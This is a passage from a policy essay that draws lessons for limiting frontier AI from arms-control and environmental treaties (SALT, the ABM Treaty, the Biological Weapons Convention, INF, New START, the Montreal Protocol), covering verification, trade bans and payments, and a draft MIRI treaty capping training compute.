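AI's commercial value is the greatest obstacle to a similar bargain. A country could renounce enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps that yield bomb material, and still run nuclear power stations. South Korea did so and went on to export reactors. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that is good at writing software is also likely to be good at attacking it. A state that gave up frontier training could still build products on other countries' models, but it could not own the most valuable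 part of the business. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to have to "pay more" for nuclear non-proliferation deals in future, and an AI deal would presumably require even more.

Software is also easier to copy than a reactor is to build. Reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can punish a customer by stopping deliveries, but someone who has copied a model's parameters can run it indefinitely. As long as AI is advancing quickly, the copy is soon out of date, and the recipient has a reason to keep complying in order to get the next version. A pause would remove that incentive, because the copied model would remain among the best in the world.

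The leading states could instead provide access through their own servers and cut it off after a violation. This option most resembles the fuel supply that gave Washington leverage over Taiwan. But recipients would risk the kind of cut-off that Europeans already fear from Washington, and they could use open-weight models instead.

Security guarantees might work better for American allies. Washington could promise to help defend their power grids, banks and armed forces against attacks that use AI. If Lanoszka is right that troops make a promise believable, the equivalent might be American specialists and defensive systems working permanently inside the ally's networks. Japan or Australia could find that valuable, and would have something to lose by breaking the agreement. But few of these allies have a frontier programme to give up, so the guarantee would mainly secure their help in policing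 chips and data centres. Washington could not offer it to China, which would not trust American specialists near its networks.

A two-class AI treaty would also have to decide which states belong in each class. Building a bomb took years, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off date left little doubt about who qualified. Announcing a date in advance for AI might start a rush to qualify, much as the nuclear powers hurried through tests before the pause of 1958. Withdrawal would be more dangerous than it is under the nuclear treaty. Three months' notice gives other governments some time to react to a nuclear programme, but a developer could switch chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a week.

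Governments in the lower class would have more than 50 years of experience with Article VI, and would be foolish to accept another promise without dates or inspection. They could ask for a treaty that expires after perhaps five years unless a majority of them votes to renew it. That would give them more leverage than the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995. The leading states might object that a short treaty encourages everyone else to prepare for its end by, for example, stockpiling chips.

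## Two agreements of 1972, on missiles and on biological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals. In May 1972 the two countries limited their own missiles and missile defences for the first time, in agreements that each could check by satellite. Dario Amodei has used the negotiations that produced them, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), as a model for AI. Six weeks earlier the same governments had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It banned germ weapons completely but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

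### Why missile defence came to look self-defeating

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed this among the reasons why the United States had to decide whether to build its own.

McNamara opposed a heavy system. According to a 1967 press report (Papers Past, *U.S. Nuclear Power*), he told senators in secret that it would cost $40 billion and that the Soviet Union would act to offset it. In a speech that September, he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" and announced a lighter system, meant mainly to defend against China (U.S. Department of Defense, *18 September 1967*, 1967).

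Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping one more warhead costs 3 and adding one more costs 1. If a country spends 300 on interceptors to stop 100 warheads, its rival can restore the threat by spending 100 on 100 more. Both have spent money and neither is safer. A weak defence can also look aggressive, because it might stop the few missiles a rival had left after being attacked first, even though it could not stop a full attack.

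Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. When President Johnson raised the subject in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin answered that the real problem was offensive weapons. But the Moscow system was not very good, and the United States was developing missiles with several warheads that could overwhelm it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a larger American missile defence, which Soviet engineers would have struggled to match. Nixon also had reason to bargain, because the Senate came within one vote of refusing to fund the American defence.

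Historians disagree about how much of the treaty this reasoning explains. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that Nixon's administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks the search for stability does not fully explain the talks, and that both governments also wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both views are compatible with the cost argument, because governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons.

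### Limits that both sides could accept

In 1964 the United States, then far ahead, proposed freezing both countries' missile forces, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States. The figures below come from the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021).

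| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each submarine launcher above the starting level had to replace an older launcher, so the totals stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could therefore keep 38 per cent more launchers, though the two forces were roughly equal overall. Nixon accepted this because the United States was well ahead in bombers, which the agreement did not count, and its missiles carried more warheads. The United States was also building no new land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly.

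The ABM Treaty had no expiry date and allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) limits each area to 100 interceptors and records that the two governments cut the number of areas to one each in 1974. The United States closed its only site within months of activating it in October 1975 because it cost too much for the little protection it gave, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

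### Checking by satellite

The 1972 missile agreements relied on "national technical means", a euphemism for spy satellites and other equipment that a state operates from outside its rival's territory. The United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide weapons from them. Garwin and Sagdeev say in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty and Limits on Space Weapons* that these promises set the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring. A joint commission handled complaints and ambiguous cases.

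This worked because the limited items were large and slow to build. A missile silo takes many months to dig, and a nationwide defence would have needed huge radars that take years to complete. Each side could therefore expect to have a long time to respond if the other tried to exceed the limits.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. Krasnoyarsk only partly fits this complaint.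 The Reagan administration protested loudly, but the United States stayed in the treaty throughout the six-year dispute.

### What the launcher limits missed

Satellites could count silos, but they couldn't see how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried three warheads, each able to hit a different target. The SALT agreement did not limit these multiple warheads.

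Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 silos and has none left, while the other side still has 500. With three warheads per missile, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Multiple warheads therefore increased the temptation to attack first, which the talks were supposed to prevent.

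The negotiators had discussed a ban in 1970. The United States proposed banning testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. The Americans had already tested their system and the Soviets had not, so each proposal suited the side that made it. Both proposals failed, and both countries added thousands of warheads over the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the bargaining for Nixon, later said he regretted not thinking harder about the consequences.

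### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. American trials at sea had suggested that germs could kill over very large areas, but officials doubted that the armed forces would ever use them. Their effects depended on the weather and took days to appear, and a contagious disease could spread back to the attacker. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, argued that because germ weapons were cheap, the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it by developing them.

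The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A government that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them because it had already given up its own biological weapons and expected to lose little if others cheated.

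Inspection would have been difficult anyway. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and its owners can destroy the evidence quickly.

Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected and revealed the scale of the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

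Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were also cheating. He changed his mind when he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. A few such visits in the 1970s would have removed one of the justifications for the Soviet programme, though they might not have stopped it.

The United States was sincere in renouncing biological weapons, but it gave up little because it did not want them. The Soviet Union could make the same promise without giving anything up, since nobody could check whether it complied. Signing therefore did not show which government intended to keep its promise. The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons had the same weakness, and so would an AI pledge that covered only what governments already intended to avoid.

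Such a promise can still be useful. The convention made germ weapons shameful, and most of its members have probably never tried to build any. In 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention. American officials said that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose biodefence work and company secrets.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

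Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of objection explains why most arms races go unrestrained. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both gain by agreeing to avoid it. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain why they don't, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state will keep to a limit only if its rival is likely enough to catch it cheating.
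2. If the rival can see enough with satellites or spies, the two can agree without inspectors.
3. Otherwise the state must open itself to inspection, which may also reveal targets, weaknesses and unrelated secrets.
4. If the rival learns too much, it may do better to attack or to build up its own forces than to honour the agreement.
5. So an agreement needs a level of inspection that is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state. Sometimes no such level exists.

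They express the first step as an inequality. If a state values the next period as much as this one, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, k is the cost of the programme, and G is how much more the cheater would gain from success than from being caught.

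Faster breakout makes agreement harder even if inspection becomes no more dangerous. With invented values of S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, a secret programme with a 10 per cent chance of success each year requires a detection rate of at least 44 per cent, and one with a 15 per cent chance requires at least 76 per cent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent rate, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second.

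The theory also implies that if inspections revealed whether each side was complying and nothing else, two rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. This holds only if inspectors can be nearly certain whether a state is complying, which is more realistic for missile factories than for AI research.

### How well the evidence fits

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case of a government being suspected of hiding weapons when it was protecting its own security. It had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it still obstructed UN inspectors. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that both hid weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Washington took his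 resistance as proof that he had weapons, and invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away to protect its secrets could be misread in the same way.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to look closely, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

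Coe and Vaynman also compare the failed missile freeze of 1964 with SALT, and credit better satellites for the later success. Their explanation gains support from the negotiators' decision to limit launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles. But a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, so the move towards parity may have mattered as much.

The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of military spending in the past two centuries. Fear of inspection may not have caused all of that spending, since rivals could have had other reasons to arm in each case.

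Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement under which neither side arms. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union never had a deal on biological weapons, so the Biological Weapons Convention is not the exception it appears to be, even though governments signed it when nobody could check compliance.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty needed inspectors because these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites.

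In the first round of talks, which broke down in 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place. Soviet negotiators refused, because inspectors would also learn about missiles the treaty allowed. American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have asked to see stealth technology.

The second round produced a narrower plan, under which each side would station inspectors permanently outside one missile factory. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked very similar to the permitted SS-25, and the same plant made both. American engineers designed a scanner that could identify banned missiles leaving the gate without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another device, which distinguished the two missiles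 by the neutrons from their warheads.

Soviet politics mattered too. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues concluded that the generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, whose exposure would embarrass the army but not help the Americans win a war. The scanner might have achieved little under a leader who still believed the generals.

The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied.

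### How New START lapsed

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The Kyiv Independent also lists limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers in all. Each side could make 18 inspections a year and received data about the other's forces twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* On some visits, inspectors counted the warheads on an opened missile while covers hid the warheads' design, a way of counting that SALT lacked.

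The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

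American officials wanted a new agreement that covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks and said the two largest nuclear powers should reduce their arsenals first. A limit that had satisfied the United States and Russia as equal rivals became less attractive to the United States as China caught up. An American-Chinese agreement on AI could face the same problem if another country or group of companies came close to the frontier.

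Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and its rivals want to overturn it. The 1987 treaty is a problem for this view, though he could answer that Gorbachev's aims were unusual. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes the milder point that one should ask whether rivals want to negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. Better inspection would not have saved New START, because by 2026 neither government was seriously trying to restore it.

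### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

Satellites can see a large data centre's cooling equipment, which gives some idea of how much power the site uses. The United States and China could therefore limit the number or size of such sites with few inspectors, much as SALT limited silos. But, like any cap on compute, the limit would weaken as training methods improved. If their efficiency doubled every year, a five-year limit like SALT's would allow 32 times as much useful training at the end as at the beginning.

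Someone has to look more closely to learn whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or just serving customers. A visitor with free access might copy the model's parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. The visitor could also discover training methods or see what the armed forces use the model for. A government considering sabotage would learn where to strike. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore applies strongly to AI, since a stolen model, unlike a stolen missile design, is useful at once.

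Researchers have proposed several ways to show less:

- Training a large model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, and serving customers usually requires much less. Inspectors could check the cables, or seal devices onto them that limit the flow of data, without reading the data itself.
- In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint does not reveal the parameters. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would have parts of them repeated to see whether the fingerprints matched.
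- The repeat could run on a sealed computer that both governments had examined, inside the developer's own building. It would report only whether the declaration was true, much as the factory scanner of 1987 reported only whether a missile was banned.

These ideas are promising, but rival governments do not appear to have tried them on each other. Each would have to trust that the other had not hidden something in the chips or the sealed computer, and the Chinese government is already wary of American chips. Repeated runs rarely match exactly, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a cheating government might exploit. Inspectors also cannot find undeclared data centres by checking the declared ones.

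Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that nothing comparable can yet detect harmful AI behaviour in advance. This is a serious objection to a capability threshold, but a less serious one to a cap on compute, because chips, cables and electricity are physical.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the conflict between openness and security if both sides trusted it. Beijing would be cautious because UN inspectors were used for spying in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman also note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran opened civilian plants to close inspection but mostly left military bases alone. An AI agreement could similarly cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones. Both armed forces would probably insist on that exemption, which would be tolerable only while the military sites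 were too small to train a frontier model. Each side could check this roughly by using satellites to observe the sites' power supply.

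## The Montreal Protocol and the use of trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Only 24 countries signed it in September 1987, but every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Reluctant governments joined because members could refuse to trade with outsiders and because rich countries paid poorer ones to comply.

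### How much scientists knew at each step

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and pushed the contents out of spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

| | What scientists could show | What governments did |
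|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | A plausible mechanism, but no measured loss | The United States banned most CFC spray cans |
| 1985 | A "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica, cause disputed | They signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits |
| 1987 | CFCs were the main suspect | At Montreal they agreed to halve CFC use by 1998 |
| 1988–90 | CFCs were the main cause | In London they agreed to end CFC use by 2000 |

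The evidence against CFCs strengthened unevenly. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that in 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned spray cans in 1977 if they had known what they knew by then. In 1985, British scientists found that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Existing models had not predicted this ozone hole, and some scientists blamed winds or solar activity. The negotiators in Montreal deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was unproven. Research flights in September 1987 produced strong evidence against CFCs, but scientists did not announce it until two weeks after the signing.

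Governments accepted a binding limit on CFCs before the science was settled, but agreed to end CFC use only once it was settled. They interpreted the same evidence differently. The European Community preferred to wait and learn more. It proposed a freeze, the United States proposed a 95 per cent cut, and the 50 per cent cut was a compromise. Britain, home to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest CFC producers, was especially cautious.

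### Why the United States would have gained by acting alone

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the treaty would be worth to Americans, mainly in skin cancer deaths avoided by 2165.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | The United States cuts alone | All parties cut |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |

These figures are open to question, because they extend almost two centuries ahead and the EPA wanted strong controls. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, unilateral cuts would have been worth more than six times their cost. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, since it gained from restraint whatever others did. According to Sunstein, a similar study by the president's economic advisers settled a dispute within the Reagan administration.

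The United States still needed other countries to act in the long run. The EPA expected ozone to fall by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls and by 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because CFC use was growing elsewhere. With the treaty, the loss would be about 1 per cent.

### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the danger "purely speculative" in the 1970s but supported international limits in 1986. It had made progress on substitutes, and CFCs were not especially profitable. American producers had already lost much of their home market to the spray-can ban, while European producers had kept theirs and overtaken them. An international limit would put foreign competitors under the same rules and create a world market for the substitutes. Some European officials suspected that American companies had already developed them in secret.

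Sunstein considers DuPont's exact motives unclear, though concern for its reputation probably played a part. The company wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that production would not move to countries outside it. ICI came to see the same commercial opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Parties to the protocol had to stop buying CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. They considered extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but dropped the idea after experts advised that it was impractical. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the protocol's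 limits.

The economist Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, says that members never had to impose these restrictions, because other governments believed they would. A member that closed its CFC factories did not want the business to move abroad, so it had its own reason to carry out the threat. Each new member also shrank the market open to countries still outside, which made the threat worse for them. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

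### Time and money for poorer countries

China and India objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Sunstein suggests that they also had less to gain, because the extra skin cancers would mostly affect people with light skin. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* adds that India was planning to expand production. If both countries had stayed out of the protocol and their households had bought CFC refrigerators, they could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

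The 1987 treaty gave developing countries that used few CFCs per person ten extra years to comply, and let them increase their use in the meantime. It included little about funding, and China and India did not join. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. The Fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Sunstein gives a higher initial figure of $400 million. By 2009, rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion.

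In the London text, the parties also recognised that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could notify the other parties, which then could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered its case. Decisions by the Fund's committee needed majorities among both donors and recipients. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

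These terms made the promise of payment believable, much as delivering chips in instalments might. If donors stopped paying, they would weaken their claim that recipients had to comply. The cost was also modest and easy to estimate, which helped donors agree.

### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett has long argued that a treaty must enforce itself, because there is no world government to enforce it. It has to attract members, keep them compliant and change what they do, and a treaty can easily achieve the first two by requiring very little. He thinks the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, failed this test. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could threaten not to take part unless it got an easier target.

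Without penalties, a demanding treaty tends to have few members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) illustrate this with an example in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. A country gives up 5 by contributing, and its contribution brings 2 to every country, including itself. If three countries contribute together, each gets 6 in return for the 5 it gives up, and each knows that the deal will collapse if one leaves. A fourth member could leave without causing a collapse, so membership stops at three, however many countries there are.

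A trade ban can change this. The following example adapts a version of Barrett's payoffs from lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021), using invented numbers and leaving out the movement of production to outsiders. Ten identical countries each gain 4 by continuing to use CFCs. Each country that gives them up raises the payoff of all ten by 2 each. Without a trade ban, a country that joins the treaty loses 4 and gets back only 2, so none joins, although each would get 20 instead of 4 if all did. Suppose that members and outsiders then stop trading, which lowers each country's payoff by 1 for every country on the other side.

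| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | 13 |

A country is better off joining once six others have joined, and the remaining three then have reason to follow. But a country that joined alone would do very badly. A treaty can solve this by taking effect only when seven countries have ratified it, so that no country risks being bound with too few others. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. A payment of 2 to each country that joined would reduce the number of others needed from six to five.

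Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Wagner which found that early members of the Montreal Protocol caused others to join through its trade restriction. They also tested linking trade to the common good in a laboratory game. Groups tried the link more often when any one player could impose it, but they coordinated less well. They succeeded more often and did better overall when the link took effect only if enough players voted for it. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that outsiders may retaliate, which can make a trade penalty useless or harmful.

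### Chemical weapons and the American Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans all chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. It also restricts trade with non-parties in some chemicals with both military and commercial uses. The strictest rules applied as soon as the treaty took effect, and a ban on trade in a second group of chemicals followed three years later.

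In September 1996 the Clinton administration withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention from a Senate vote that it expected to lose. At the end of October Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the treaty, which meant that it would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. If the United States stayed out, American companies would face the treaty's trade restrictions, and the country would have no say in setting up the inspectorate. The American chemical industry, which had helped design the inspection rules, told senators that it could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports, though opponents disputed this figure. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

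The trade restrictions gave a powerful industry a reason to support inspections of its own factories, but they probably decided only some of the Senate votes. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so it gave up little military strength by joining. The Senate also added 28 conditions, one of which barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for testing.

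Trade restrictions had much less influence on governments that wanted chemical weapons. Egypt and North Korea have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again.

### How often treaties work

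Montreal could easily be an exception among treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, 82 of which could be combined statistically. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their parties intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

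The researchers then compared four features of the treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against expecting inspections alone to make an AI agreement work. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to do better, perhaps because large meetings weaken a text to satisfy everyone. They conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

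That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The studies cover 53 of the more than 250,000 existing treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a score that combines the size of the effect with how certain the finding was. It would also be hard to detect this way whether a treaty had prevented a war, because nobody can observe a war that did not happen.

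The estimated effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification. This may be because negotiations themselves change how governments behave, or because governments sign when they have already decided to change, as the United States had with CFCs.

### Which of these incentives exist for AI

The United States could calculate what CFC controls were worth because it knew roughly what other chemicals would cost and how ultraviolet light affects skin. Governments have no comparable estimate for limits on frontier AI, since experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. A country could still benefit from adopting some measures alone, such as tests to prevent its own developers' AI agents from hacking its hospitals. Such rules might also give those developers a reason to want their foreign competitors tested, since they would already be paying for strict tests at home.

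The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes among the reasons why the ozone problem was easier to solve than it looks, along with scientific consensus and a danger that is simple to explain. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but a company can't replace a frontier model with something equally useful that lacks its dangerous abilities. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering could do some of the same work, and companies that sold them might support limits for the same reasons as DuPont. Some of the CFC substitutes are themselves powerful greenhouse gases, which the parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce.

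Large private gains can also remove the tipping point. If each country in the example gained 12 instead of 4 by keeping the technology, staying out would be worth 21 when all nine others had joined, and joining would still be worth 20. The trade ban would then fail however many countries joined, even though every country would be better off if all gave up the technology than if none did. A harsher ban could restore the tipping point, but it would also do more harm to members, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

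Members of an AI agreement could deny outsiders chips or refuse to buy their AI services. They would struggle to identify a car or a drug that a foreign company had designed with a forbidden model. Much the same problem led the ozone negotiators to drop their third ban. Customs officers also can't stop people from downloading open-weight models. The largest economies belonged to the ozone treaty when its members threatened outsiders, but a coalition that threatened the United States or China over AI would have to expect retaliation.

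A ten-year grace period would be harmless if given to countries many years from the frontier, but it would give China more than enough time to overtake an America that had stopped. Payments would also be hard to set. A fund can check what it costs to convert a factory, but nobody knows what a frontier programme is worth, and the country giving it up has every reason to exaggerate. Donors could agree on a price for technical help to smaller states, which might include test laboratories and secure data centres.

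Cheating on CFCs was also much less dangerous than cheating on AI limits would be. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 from routine air measurements and a year later traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The producers gained some cheap material for making foam, and the ozone layer could tolerate several years of delay. Air measurements would not reveal a secret training run, and a rival might have only months to respond.

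## Draft agreements on advanced AI and what they offer each state

The most detailed plans for limiting frontier AI come from research groups and the head of one company, and neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted any of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to halt development well before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, would let the United States and China advance together under a common limit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the two countries to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Each plan would affect the seven-month American lead differently, so a government that liked one might well refuse the others.

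### A treaty to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. It would rule out a repeat of DeepSeek's R1, which the authors think took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

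Members would gather their AI chips in monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s together anywhere else. At 40 per cent of peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about nine days to perform 10²² FLOP and two and a half years for 10²⁴. A small company could still train small models, but a hidden cluster of that size would be nearly useless for breaking the ban.

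The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think the cap would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the training needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

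An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states might join later. In an essay on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI adds that a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, unless the Council objected. Inspectors could demand access at 24 hours' notice if there were credible concerns.

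The draft mainly offers Washington protection against the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put this risk at around 10 per cent, far more than governments accept from nuclear power stations. A halt would also make war, mass unemployment and misuse less likely, so a government could support it even if it did not fear extinction. Scher and colleagues want China in the treaty because they expect a Chinese company to catch up after only about six months if the United States paused alone. If only those two countries paused, they think another developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years.

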